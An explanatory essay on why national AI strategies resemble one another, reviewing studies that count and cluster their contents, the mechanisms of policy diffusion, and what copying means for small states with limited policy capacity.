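# Why national AI strategies converge and what copying means for small states

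## National AI strategies and the idea of policy diffusion

A national AI strategy is a government document, under any title, that deals only with artificial intelligence (AI) and covers the whole country. Canada published the first in 2017. By the end of 2025 about 95 countries had one, including the United States and China but also Lesotho, Malta and Jamaica. Many of these documents make the same promises: more research, more skills, ethical AI, and a leading place in the region or the world. Governments may have arrived at these promises independently because they all face the same technology, or they may have taken them from each other, a regional body, a consultancy or, in the last few years, an AI text generator. The difference matters a good deal to small states, which have few officials to write a strategy and almost no influence over the companies that build the most capable systems.

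### What a strategy contains, and what it is not

*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) applies the definition above to 205 countries and territories. It includes documents with titles like "action plan" or "policy framework", but excludes digital strategies that only have a chapter on AI. Mauritius's AI-only strategy therefore counts, but its newer blueprint for digital transformation, which has a section on AI, does not. Plans for one sector or one arm of government are also excluded, so Canada's AI strategy for its federal public service is not a national AI strategy, despite its similar title.

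Most strategies combine goals, ways of reaching them and principles to respect. The goals include becoming an AI leader, building capacity, attracting business and, less often, protecting national security. Governments typically promise research centres, graduate places, AI in public services, open data, help for start-ups and retraining for workers. The principles tend to be privacy, transparency and trust. *Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026) compares the strategies of 25 countries under eight headings, including public funding and the environment. The strategies gave sustained attention to research capacity and computing power, but few offered much on the environmental cost of AI. Only a minority of governments wanted to lead on technical standards, while most deferred to existing international ones.

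Canada's newest strategy, *AI for All*, is a fair example. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched it in June 2026. According to Xinhua's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026), the government wants to add nearly 200 billion Canadian dollars to the economy, create 250,000 AI-related jobs in five years and raise AI adoption from just over 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. It also plans a public supercomputer and basic AI training for all Canadians. Opposition Conservatives and independent experts called the 50-page text "very short on details", according to Global News's *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*.

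That complaint would fit a great many strategies, because a strategy is a statement of intent and isn't legally binding. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compile the Government AI Readiness Index at the consultancy Oxford Insights, note that Peru launched an updated strategy alongside national AI legislation; only the legislation creates legal duties. A strategy also provides no money by itself. Cyprus approved its National AI Strategy 2032 in November 2026 and left the major costs to a later action plan, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus approves its AI strategy. Now it must fund it* (2026). Ethiopia set aside 1.13 billion birr for AI, about 7.7 million US dollars, but Iida and colleagues found dedicated funding missing in many countries. So two governments that publish near-identical strategies won't necessarily do near-identical things.

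### From three strategies to 95

China and Finland published strategies in the same year as Canada. Until 2019, only a fairly small group of technologically advanced states had strategies, which dealt mostly with research money, talent and broad ethical commitments. Of the 74 strategy documents, including updates, that Faveri and Bhasin could read in English, 18 date from 2019, more than from any other year. By the end of 2020, 49 countries had a strategy, and by the end of 2022, 68 did. A second, smaller peak came in 2024, with 12 documents. More than half of the strategies new that year came from emerging economies, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

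Some governments were by then on their second or third strategy. Radu, in *The second generation of national AI strategies*, names eight that updated theirs between 2020 and 2022: Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Half of those have fewer than ten million people, so small states were not just late followers of big ones. The newer strategies give more weight to computing power, control over national data and safety rules than those of 2017 to 2019 did.

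Faveri and Bhasin count 95 countries with a published national AI strategy at the end of 2025, 30 with one in progress and 5 whose governments had called for one. These figures are accurate only to within a few countries. The country-by-country list in the same paper adds up to 93 published and 32 in progress. It counts all 27 EU members as having published a strategy, while the European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report* counts 24. It also includes Mexico and South Africa among the published, while Stanford HAI lists both as still drafting. Counts depend heavily on whether a draft or consultation paper qualifies and whether the document can be found. Ten of the published strategies were not publicly accessible.

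New strategies have appeared since, though the two from 2026 mentioned above don't change the total, because Canada and Cyprus already had one.

Most countries with no national AI strategy at all are small. No Pacific island state had published one by the end of 2025, and only Papua New Guinea had one under way. But the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with over 100 million people, also has none.

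### Convergence without diffusion

Policy convergence means that the policies of different jurisdictions become more alike over time, whatever the cause. One possible cause is policy diffusion, in which one government's choice changes the likelihood or content of another's.

Policies converge when they become more alike, and they diffuse when one government's choice influences another's. If most households on a street salt their front steps on an icy morning, the steps look much the same, but this may have happened without anybody looking next door, because everyone woke up to the same ice. When governments separately reach similar policies in this way, researchers speak of a common cause. If one household had never thought of salt until it saw the neighbours' steps, its steps would look the same as the others, but the salt would have spread by diffusion. Diffusion can also lead to different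 choices, as when a household sees salt kill next door's hedge and buys sand instead.

This distinction is hard to apply to AI strategies. There were none before 2017, and most governments' first strategies already resembled the others rather than growing similar over time. Governments also adopted them within a few years of each other, while the same news about machine learning was reaching all of them, so timing alone is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

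Researchers call convergence horizontal when countries' strategies become more alike, and vertical when a country's strategy resembles that of its regional body, such as the European Union or the African Union. A country can show a lot of one kind and little of the other.

### Four ways a policy travels

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become alike even when this does not make them more efficient. They argued that organisations give way to those they depend on, copy others when they are unsure what to do, and hire people whose shared professional training has taught them the same idea of good practice. Colin Bennett applied the question to governments in *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?* (1991) and warned against assuming influence wherever policies look alike. Katharina Holzinger and Christoph Knill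 took account of that warning in *Causes and Conditions of Cross-National Policy Convergence* (2005) by listing "independent problem-solving" as a cause alongside the various kinds of influence.

Most diffusion research now uses four mechanisms: learning, mimicry, competition and coercion. Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett set them out in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (2006), about the spread of free markets and democracy. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden used much the same set in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008) to study smoking restrictions in American cities. Authors use the labels differently, which causes confusion. Bennett uses "emulation" to mean drawing lessons from evidence abroad, while Simmons and colleagues use it to mean copying without such evidence, for which "mimicry" is the safer term.

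Learning, the mechanism governments like to claim, means adopting a policy because evidence from elsewhere suggests that it works. In AI policy, a ministry might study the results of Estonia's training courses for civil servants and then set up its own. But when the big wave of strategies came in 2019, the oldest was two years old, and nobody could yet know whether it had worked. Officials could learn how to organise the drafting or which topics to cover, but they could hardly have learned which strategy succeeds.

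In mimicry, a government adopts a policy because respected or similar governments have it, whether or not it has worked for them. Shipan and Volden distinguish this from learning, in which a government focuses on the policy itself rather than on who adopted it. DiMaggio and Powell expected copying where an organisation understands a technology poorly or has unclear goals, and governments facing AI in 2019 often had both problems. A national AI strategy shows mimicry when it includes an ethics chapter and a promise of regional leadership because the British and Singaporean strategies have them.

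Under competition, a government adopts a policy because it fears losing investment, talent or standing to a rival. It might offer tax breaks to data centres because the country next door has just done so, even if its own economists doubt that the centres will pay off. Competition can therefore explain why a government adopts a policy despite seeing its weaknesses, in a way that learning and mimicry do not quite match.

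Coercion means that a stronger state or body requires a policy, or attaches rewards and penalties to it. David Dolowitz and David Marsh's *Learning from Abroad* (2000) describes a range from voluntary lesson-drawing to direct imposition, with treaty obligations and loan conditions in between. In AI policy, a clear example of coercion would be a lender that funds a country's digital programme only if the government adopts a certain kind of AI framework. Malta is harder to classify. Stanford HAI notes that it updated its strategy to meet the requirements of the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI. Malta has to obey that law but also had a vote on it, and Holzinger and Knill would call this "harmonisation" rather than "imposition". Under the broader definition above, it still counts as mild coercion.

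Real cases combine these mechanisms. A finance ministry may fear a rival, admire it and have read its evaluation reports at the same time. Shipan and Volden followed the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 and found signs of all four mechanisms. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others, and smaller cities were more susceptible than large ones to competition, imitation and coercion. These findings only hint at how small states behave, because cities within one country are not sovereign. The mechanisms are even harder to test on AI strategies.

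Two channels, templates and drafting with language models, do not belong to any single one of the four mechanisms. A template is a ready-made structure for a strategy, supplied by an international body, donor, institute or consultancy. Adopting one can be a case of learning, mimicry or coercion, depending on the government's reasons. Officials or consultants may also use language models to research or write a strategy. Two governments that put similar questions to the same model could end up with the same paragraph without either having looked at the other's strategy. None of the classic texts covers this case. It fits the usual definition of diffusion badly because, although the model was trained on earlier strategies, nobody in the ministry chose to follow one.

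### Small states, middle powers and policy capacity

A small state is usually defined as a country of under about ten million people. This threshold is associated with the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations that Singapore helped to found in 1992 and that now has 108 members, more than half of the UN's membership. The forum applies the limit loosely. Rwanda, with some 14 million people, worked with Singapore on the forum's guide to AI policy, the *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), published by Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

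A middle power is a country that cannot match the United States or China in AI but has regional or international influence. Canada and South Korea are typical examples. Because the label depends on influence rather than population, some writers also apply it to small states such as Singapore.

Both kinds of country depend on others for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and agents. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, though "notable" is a broader category than "most capable". Iida and colleagues distinguish "model makers" from "model takers", and nearly every small state is a taker.

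Policy capacity is the staff, expertise, money and institutions that a government has for designing and carrying out policy. It depends only partly on population. A large population means more taxpayers and graduates in total, but a ministry needs perhaps a few dozen people who understand both AI and government, along with a budget and an administration that carries out their plans. A rich country of one million with good universities can find those people, while a poor country of 50 million may have to assign its scarce specialists to electricity, schools and hospitals first.

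The readiness index's policy capacity score gives a rough picture. Out of 100, Serbia scores 100, Estonia 96 and Singapore 85, and none of them has more than seven million people. Among much larger countries, the Democratic Republic of the Congo scores 23, Tanzania 15.5 and Uganda 12. But being small is not an advantage in itself, since the Bahamas scores 8 and Tuvalu 0. Small states told IMDA that they lack funding, data and AI experts, and that their home markets are too small for economies of scale. Even Estonia, which is on its third AI strategy and trains a tenth of its public employees each year, lacks the capacity to make models. It says that small states often have no high-performance computing or cutting-edge research.

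Iida and colleagues award these scores partly for having a clear national vision for AI, so a government can raise its score by publishing a strategy, even a copied one. That makes the scores a poor tool for explaining who copies. Some of them also look odd. Switzerland gets 39 and Tajikistan gets 54, though few people would think the Swiss civil service is the weaker of the two. Uganda gets 12, but it scores 71 for using technology in public services, slightly ahead of the United Kingdom.

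Much of the evidence on how governments with limited capacity write AI strategies comes from Kenya, Ghana and South Africa. Like many small states, these countries have few specialists to spare. But each has well over ten million people, a bigger home market and more influence in its region, so findings about them may not apply to a small state such as Fiji.

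## How similar the strategies are

National AI strategies cover much the same topics. They differ more in how much space they give each topic and in what governments propose to do about it. Researchers who check whether a topic appears therefore find the strategies nearly uniform, while those who measure its share of the text find several distinct types. The evidence that the strategies have become more alike since 2017 is weak.

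### What almost every strategy contains

Faveri and Bhasin made the most detailed count. They noted the goals, approaches and principles in each of their 74 documents and used these to build a codebook of 22 broad elements, such as "Support National AI Research". They split most of these into narrower ones, such as research centres or more graduate students. Then they reread every document, copied each passage that matched an element into a spreadsheet, and scored the document 1 for each element it contained and 0 for each it lacked.

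Support for national research appears in 71 of the 74 documents and ethical use of AI in 68. Building national capacity is a goal in 61 and becoming an AI leader in 59. Only 23 documents list human rights among their goals, and 15 list national security. Fewer than 35 include human dignity, or diversity and inclusion, among their principles. Fewer than 30 plan public consultations, and fewer than 30 concentrate on legislation.

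The low counts may understate how much attention governments give these topics. The 23 documents are those that include human rights as a goal. The codebook records rights as a principle separately, so the other 51 documents may still mention them. Strategies may omit national security because governments deal with it elsewhere. Faveri and Bhasin give the example of Canada's 2026 defence industrial strategy, which discusses AI throughout.

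The sample also leaves out strategies not written in English. Faveri and Bhasin write that this excluded 11 strategies, but their country list marks 20 as written in other languages. Six of those are from Spanish-speaking Latin America: Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay. Counting updates separately probably makes countries' strategies look slightly more alike than they are, because governments tend to repeat themselves.

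### How often two strategies agree

A count of 71 out of 74 clearly shows agreement. A count of 15 is harder to interpret, because it could mean that strategies differ or that most of them agree in leaving something out. One simple measure covers both cases. Let *p* be the share of strategies that contain an element, and draw two strategies at random. The chance that both contain it is *p* × *p*, and the chance that neither does is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*). The chance that the two strategies agree is the sum:

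agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Research support appears in 71 of the 74 strategies, so *p* is about 0.96 and agreement is 0.92. Agreement is 1 if all strategies contain an element or none does, and falls to its minimum of 0.5 when exactly half contain it. A score close to 0.5 is about what tossing a coin for each strategy would produce.

| Element | Documents (of 74) | Chance that both include it | Chance that neither does | Agreement |
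|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for research | 71 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Ethical use | 68 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Building capacity | 61 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Leadership and national security get the same score because 59 documents include leadership and 59 leave out national security. Two randomly chosen strategies would usually both lack a national security goal, and in that respect they would be alike. Strategies therefore agree when most of them omit an element, just as they do when most include it.

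When two strategies omit the same goal, that is weaker evidence of similar thinking than when both include it. One government may leave out security because it is covered in a classified defence plan, while another may never have considered it. Among pairs of strategies in which at least one has a national security goal, both have it in about 11 percent. The figure is 18 percent for human rights and still 92 percent for research support.

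On average, two random strategies agree on about 4.4 of the six elements in the table, compared with 3 if a coin toss decided whether a strategy included each element. This average probably overstates how similar they are across the whole codebook, since four of the six are among its most common elements. Strategies disagree most on elements that about half of them contain. If human dignity appears in 34 documents, the most that "fewer than 35" allows, the probability that two random strategies agree on it is 0.50, the lowest possible.

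The scores also depend on how broadly a researcher defines an element. Faveri and Bhasin's category of research support is broad enough that new university courses and training grants helped earn Spain's 2024 strategy a 1. An earlier count of 31 strategies from 2017 to 2021 used a narrower category for research and development and found it in only about three-quarters of them. Of Faveri and Bhasin's 46 documents from the same years, at most three lack research support, so at least 93 percent contain it. Because both counts cover the same years, changes in government policy can't explain the gap, and most of it must come from the definitions. Faveri and Bhasin report no test of whether a second reader would have given the same scores, though the copied passages would make such a test fairly easy.

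### Have the strategies become more alike?

Faveri and Bhasin write that national strategies have clearly been converging faster since 2020, and that governments that have yet to set their priorities therefore have less and less time to find their own solutions. This would matter a lot to the small states that still have no strategy.

The evidence is a set of charts that show how many strategies contained each element in each year. But the number of strategies published also varied, from 3 in 2017 to 5 in 2018, 18 in 2019, 9 in 2020, 11 in 2021, 5 in 2022, 6 in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 5 in 2025. (A chart legend gives 6 for 2025, but only 5 makes the total 74.) If nine in ten strategies had mentioned ethics every year, the charts would still show a sharp rise in 2019, a fall in 2022 and another rise in 2024, even though governments' interest in ethics had not changed.

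Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge this problem. They decided against yearly percentages because some years have too few documents, and in 2017 a single strategy would have moved the result by 33 percentage points. That is a good reason not to compare single years, but they could have compared longer periods, since their sample has 35 documents up to the end of 2020 and 39 after that.

Such a comparison would also fit the way researchers often measure convergence, as a fall in the variation between countries. For an element that is either present or absent, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and agreement is 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*). So the strategies have converged on an element if agreement is higher in the later group than in the earlier one.

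The published totals aren't enough to run this test, but they limit what it could show. Only three documents lack research support. Even if all three came out before 2021, the share with research support would have risen only from 91 to 100 percent, which is too small a change to show much acceleration. Fifteen documents lack the goal of AI leadership. If all 15 came out before 2021, the share with that goal rose from 57 to 100 percent, which would be strong convergence. But the share could also have stayed the same, or fallen from 100 to as low as 62 percent if all 15 came out later.

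Faveri and Bhasin also report that explainability (being able to say why an AI system produced a result) and reliability became more common principles after 2020. This finding is easier to believe, because governments published fewer strategies in every later year than in 2019, so a principle that appeared in more strategies in a later year than in 2019 would really have become more common. But a new principle makes strategies less alike at first. Agreement on explainability is perfect when no government mentions it, falls towards 0.5 as the first half of governments adopt it, and recovers only as the rest follow.

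So we know that the strategies are similar, but not that they have become more so since 2017.

### Measuring emphasis instead of presence

Yes-or-no coding gives a strategy with one sentence on ethics the same score as a strategy with a long chapter on it. Other researchers have measured how much of each strategy a theme takes up and found much more variety.

This was already visible in the first wave. A computer analysis of the same 31 strategies from 2017 to 2021 divided their text into three themes: state-led development of AI, control of its risks, and promotion of private initiative. Every strategy included all three, but in very different proportions. Control made up more than 70 percent of the Estonian and German strategies, and development more than 70 percent of the Japanese and Russian ones.

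In *How countries write their AI futures* (May 2026), Antoine and Chalmers tested the popular idea that countries follow an American, European or Chinese model of AI policy. They took the latest strategy of each of 56 countries from x.Machina, a database they co-founded, and scored it on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring does not depend on particular keywords, so two strategies can have similar scores even if they use different vocabulary. Grouping countries with similar profiles gave four clusters.

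None of these clusters looks like a geopolitical bloc. The United States is in a cluster with Britain, Australia and Ireland, but also with Bangladesh, Brazil and Ethiopia. China's cluster includes India, Japan, Estonia and Singapore, and few people would say India or Japan follows a Chinese model. EU members are split: France and Germany are in the largest cluster with Canada, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, while Italy, Denmark and Sweden are with the United States. The strategies in the fourth and smallest cluster (Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi and the United Arab Emirates) deal only lightly with all eight themes.

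Small states appear in all four clusters, so we can't infer much from a country's population about what its government will emphasise. Three of the five countries in the "light" cluster are small states, but five countries are too few to prove anything, and Estonia and Singapore are in other clusters. Some placements are out of date because Canada and Cyprus have since adopted new strategies.

In *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, Singh, Dua and Shehu compared the strategies of 53 countries with documents from the EU and six international organisations. They used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together into topics and describes each document as a mixture of those topics. The program does not name the topics, so the researchers had ChatGPT suggest labels based on the most prominent words in each. Researchers normally have to choose how many topics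 the program should find, which can distort the result, so the team ran thousands of models and merged similar topics until 18 remained.

The United States, China and Canada each have a topic that no other country shares, and Japan shares one only with South Korea. Spain shares a topic with a mostly Latin American group, and the World Bank shares one with India, Egypt, Mauritius, Uganda, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Singh and his co-authors conclude that no great power sets the pattern for everyone else and that the other countries do more than follow.

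Their own results also show a good deal of uniformity. Thirty of the 53 countries, along with the EU, share one topic, which covers digital programmes, labour markets, public trust and ministerial initiatives. Most of the 30 are European, but they also include Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Australia and Uganda. Most of the small European states in the sample are in this group, including Malta, Luxembourg and Cyprus. Finland is an exception and shares a topic only with Sweden. Estonia is in the large group but also has a topic of its own, about legal liability and obstacles to using AI.

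The distinctive strategies therefore come mostly from countries with strong AI research, while many other countries, large and small, write theirs in a similar way. The authors interpret the separate topics as a sign that leaders have unique strategies. That may be right, but a topic that appears in only one country can also result from unusual vocabulary in its document. The American topic's label includes "federalism", and the Canadian one includes university fellowships and AI faculty.

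### Why the studies disagree

Two strategies could both discuss all eight of Antoine and Chalmers's themes but emphasize different ones. One might devote half its pages to ethics and regulation, and the other half its pages to growth and innovation. Faveri and Bhasin's method would score both a 1 on every theme, showing perfect agreement, while Antoine and Chalmers's method would place them far apart. The two results are compatible because the first method records whether a theme appears and the second measures how much weight it gets.

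Singh's own team provides some support for this. In a separate analysis of ministry and agency documents from 38 countries, which excluded the national strategies, they found five main topics. George Mason University's *Unpacking the ‘AI wardrobe’* (2025) reports that the economy appears in 36 of the countries, contracts and liability in 35, transport in 33, and data and education in 30 each. Under the formula above, agreement is 0.90 on the economy and 0.67 on data or education, much the same range as most of Faveri and Bhasin's results. So even researchers who emphasise variety find something close to uniformity when they count which topics are present. In Singh's "wardrobe" metaphor, governments choose from similar items but combine them into different outfits.

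Broad yes-or-no categories make strategies look more alike than they are, because almost any document will fit them. Topic models and clustering tend to exaggerate differences. Most clustering methods will divide any collection into groups, even if the documents hardly differ. Researchers also usually remove the most common words, like "AI" and "strategy", before they run a topic model, and this removes some of what the documents share.

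The topics in a topic model can also reflect writing style rather than policy. Spanish-language strategies are often built around "ejes", or axes, and the word "axis" appears in the label of the Latin American topic. Singh's team suggests that governments in the region took this structure from Spain's plan, but it may just be a common way to organise a document in Spanish. The model can't show which explanation is right.

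In *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (2023), Denford, Dawson and Desouza checked 34 strategies for the presence or absence of dozens of small items, then rated each country high, medium or low on six attributes, such as data management, AI governance and the industries it targets. The United States rated high on all six and Canada low on all six. Only three pairs of countries had identical profiles: Belgium and the United Kingdom, France and Serbia, and Sweden and the United Arab Emirates.

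Finding only three matching pairs is weak evidence of variety, because three ratings on six attributes allow 729 different profiles. If all of these were equally likely, the 561 possible pairs among 34 countries would produce fewer than one match on average. Exact matches would therefore be rare even if governments copied each other quite a lot. Denford and colleagues found plenty of agreement on individual items. Every plan included research funding, school education, higher education and the use of AI in health care. None mentioned using AI for immigration or the courts, which is another case of plans agreeing by leaving out the same things.

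If clusters captured something solid about countries, different studies should put the same countries together. Often they don't.

| Country | Antoine and Chalmers | Singh and colleagues | Denford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | With France, Germany and South Korea | A topic of its own | Low on all six attributes |
| Estonia | With China, India and Japan | The large European topic and one of its own | With Qatar and Spain on the ethics of algorithms |
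| Singapore | With China, India and Japan | The large European topic | With Canada and Russia on building capacity |
| Sweden | With the United States and Bangladesh | The large European topic and one with Finland | Identical to the United Arab Emirates |
| United Arab Emirates | With Cyprus, Finland and Jamaica | The large European topic and one with the World Bank | Identical to Sweden |

The two studies agree on Belgium and the United Kingdom, which have identical profiles in Denford and colleagues' study and fall in the same cluster in Antoine and Chalmers's. They disagree elsewhere partly because Denford and colleagues used strategies from 2023 or earlier, and partly because results depend on which document is chosen for each country. For the United States, Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 action plan, and they note that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would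 have put the country elsewhere on their map. Studies also disagree about which countries have a strategy. Antoine and Chalmers include Malawi and Moldova, while Faveri and Bhasin found no national AI strategy in either.

Results can also differ between studies by the same team. In George Mason University's earlier account, the American, Chinese and Japanese strategies shared a main topic, dominated by science and engineering. In the later paper each has a different topic, and Singh writes in *AI’s Shadow Global Governance* (Project Syndicate, 2026) that China and the United States do not cluster with any other state. The general finding that emphasis varies a lot therefore seems more reliable than any particular grouping of countries.

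### Agreement on headings, disagreement on means

Strategies can also give a theme the same weight and still propose different things. Faveri and Bhasin call this "divergence within convergence", a term from Michael Howlett and Jeremy Rayner's 2006 work on how European countries manage natural resources. Jamaica's 2024 strategy aims to teach citizens digital skills, and Canada's 2022 update aims to raise productivity through excellent research, but Faveri and Bhasin count both as building capacity. They also cite Sweden, which connects AI with a resilient society, and Italy, which connects it with competitive industry, as evidence of the same consensus on innovation and skills.

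All 25 governments in Radu's conference study deal with retraining workers and with rules for data, but they "have crafted different sets of solutions". They differ most clearly in how they encourage businesses to buy and use AI. Some strategies contain an extensive set of subsidies, tax credits for small firms and requirements for public purchasing, while others only mention such measures. This difference is bigger than it looks on paper because, unlike a sentence in favour of innovation, a subsidy costs money every year.

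A comparison of wider AI policy shows a similar pattern. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, lists seven objectives shared by every jurisdiction it covers, including innovation, fundamental rights and national security. Each jurisdiction ranks them and trades them off differently, and these choices can change over time. National security is on the list even though only 15 of Faveri and Bhasin's 74 documents have it as a goal. CERRE covers AI governance as a whole, not only strategies, so this difference fits the suspicion that governments care about security but write about it in other documents.

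The gap between heading and content is widest on ethics. Nearly all strategies endorse ethical AI, but fewer than half include human dignity or diversity, and fewer still plan to consult the public. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which a government adopts the language of ethics without doing much about it. The worry is reasonable, but their counts can't confirm it because a strategy's wording doesn't show what a government enforces. A government might protect people well through privacy law and courts without using the word "dignity" in its AI strategy.

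## How to tell copying from separate answers

A strategy's wording doesn't show where its ideas came from either, so a researcher who wants to show copying needs more than resemblance.

### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented data on marriage and descent customs in 350 cultures to the Royal Anthropological Institute. Certain customs tended to go with more complex societies, and Tylor took this as a sign that societies develop through the same stages. The statistician Francis Galton, who was present, objected that some of these cultures might have borrowed their customs from each other or inherited them from a common ancestor, in which case Tylor did not have 350 separate cases. Comparative researchers still call this Galton's problem.

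With AI strategies it can mislead in both directions. A minister who hears that 68 of 74 strategies endorse ethical AI may take this for 68 independent judgements, when some governments only repeated what others had written. Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent cases a sample is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *d*)

Here *n* is the number of strategies, *m* is the size of the groups within which governments influence each other, and *d* runs from 0 (strategies in the same group are no more alike than those in different groups) to 1 (they are identical). For example, suppose 95 strategies fall into groups of five and *d* is 0.5. They then count as 95 / 3, or about 32, independent strategies.

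Strategies can look alike without one having influenced another. Antoine and Chalmers scored how much each text stresses delivery, such as infrastructure and public services. China and Scotland had very similar scores, but Scottish officials are very unlikely to have been following Beijing.

A resemblance is stronger evidence of copying if it would be unlikely without copying. In another invented example, 98 percent of governments that copy include a section on research, but so do 93 percent of those that work alone. Finding such a section multiplies the odds of copying by only 98/93, or about 1.05. If an identical 20-word sentence turns up in 5 percent of copied strategies and in one in 10,000 independent ones, finding it multiplies the odds by 500. Topics that nearly every strategy contains therefore show that the strategies are similar, but they are poor evidence of copying.

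Similar circumstances can probably lead governments to similar policies without any copying. Lin Zhu and three co-authors compared 200 official AI documents issued in the United States and China between 2016 and July 2024 (summarised in Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, 2026). The two national governments took very different approaches, but their regions did not. California and Guangdong both sought talent and ties between universities and firms, while Montana and Qinghai, which have little AI industry, wrote modest, general plans. Wealth and technological capacity explained the resemblance better than the political system did.

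The California-Guangdong pair is imperfect evidence of separate answers, because planners worldwide have studied Silicon Valley for decades. Montana and Qinghai make a better case, since they are unlikely to have copied each other. But the study looked closely at only four regions in each country, and many American states had adapted the same federal guidance.

### What each explanation predicts

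If national strategies would look similar under every explanation, researchers have to look for evidence that would differ between them. The table lists what they would expect to find if each explanation were the only one that applied.

| Explanation | When governments publish | Who resembles whom | Shared wording | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Soon after the same news or shock, whatever others have done | Countries with similar wealth, industry and research | Same topics, few identical sentences | Each country revises as its own situation changes |
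| Learning | Once results from early adopters exist | Followers resemble the countries with good results | Borrowed measures, adapted, perhaps with evaluations cited | Governments drop what has failed elsewhere |
| Mimicry | Soon after admired or similar governments, before any results | Followers resemble leaders or peers | Borrowed headings, slogans and promises | Weak follow-up, and the text survives even if the original fails |
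| Competition | Soon after a rival moves | Rivals for the same investment or talent | Similar incentives in different words | Governments match each new offer |
| Coercion | Close to a deadline or a payment | Members of one bloc, or clients of one lender | Terms from the law or agreement | Compliance fades if the pressure ends |
| Templates | After the supplier publishes a guide or sends advisers | Clients of one supplier, even on different continents | Same order of sections, and some identical passages | Depends on why the government took the template |
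| Drafting with language models | Mostly from 2023 | Users of similar tools, with no regional pattern | Stock phrases and similar outlines | Nothing distinctive |

A country's neighbours are often also its rivals, speak its language and deal with the same donors, so if it publishes a strategy a year after they do, mimicry, competition, coercion and templates could all explain the timing. This problem isn't limited to AI. Fabrizio Gilardi, a political scientist who works on diffusion, wrote in 2010 that the evidence is usually too ambiguous to distinguish between competition, learning and emulation, and he found learning especially elusive.

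Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) argue in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. In their mathematical model, governments know where a policy stands ideologically but not how well it will work. They choose once, see some results and choose again. The model produces very similar patterns whether each government sees only its own results or everybody's. Adam (2015), a simulation study of policy learning, takes up the same criticism and describes the alternative to diffusion as individual problem-solving by independent states.

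A good policy lasts and a bad one disappears whether governments watch each other or just try things for themselves, so this pattern alone doesn't show copying. Clearer evidence that governments watch each other is a government rejecting a policy it has never tried because the policy failed elsewhere. Gilardi (2016) points out that researchers can study how governments abandon policies as well as how they adopt them. For AI strategies, studying abandonment would be more useful but also harder, because governments usually stop mentioning a strategy rather than announce that they have given it up.

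Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, tested the predictions about timing and region on a related policy. An AI register is a public list of the AI systems that government bodies use. Das and Guha recorded which of 23 possible fields, such as a system's name, purpose or risks, each of 16 registers contained. They compared every pair of registers by dividing the number of fields that both had by the number that at least one had. The 120 pairs scored between 0.21 and 0.85, with an average of 0.53.

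If registers spread by copying, those set up at about the same time might be more alike. The 82 pairs that started within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for the other 38. But when Das and Guha shuffled the starting years among the registers many times, about 18 percent of the shuffles produced a gap at least that large, so the result is no evidence of copying. The registers didn't form clear regional groups either. Chile's and Colombia's were the most similar, but the next most similar pair was Mexico's and Public Sector Tech Watch, a European database.

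This is only weak evidence against copying, because there are only 16 registers and most began close together. The timing test can also miss copying. If a government copies a famous register from five years earlier, the two are very similar but have distant dates, which counts as evidence against diffusion. Das and Guha themselves say that a register's form can spread without its design, and that similar designs alone cannot establish borrowing.

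### The standard adoption model

To study timing properly, researchers usually turn to a method that Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry applied to American state lotteries in 1990. It asks, for each country and each year, how likely a government without a strategy was to publish one. A country stays in the data until it publishes its first strategy and then drops out, because it can no longer adopt for the first time. If *h* is the chance of publishing in a given year, the model is:

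log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *a* + *b* × traits + *c* for that year + *r* × exposure

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps *h* between 0 and 1. The constant *a* sets a starting level. Traits are the country's own characteristics, such as income or policy capacity. The year term *c* raises or lowers the chance for everybody at once, as the arrival of ChatGPT may have done. Exposure is a weighted count of the countries that already had a strategy at the end of the previous year:

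exposure of country *i* = sum over other countries *j* of *w*(*i*, *j*) × *y*(*j*)

Here *y*(*j*) is 1 if country *j* already had a strategy and 0 if not, and *w*(*i*, *j*) sets how much *j* counts for *i*. Researchers often make each country's weights add up to 1, so that exposure runs from 0 to 1. If *r* is clearly above zero, governments were more likely to publish a strategy when the countries that matter to them had already done so. The choice of weights determines which countries those are, and so the kind of influence being tested.

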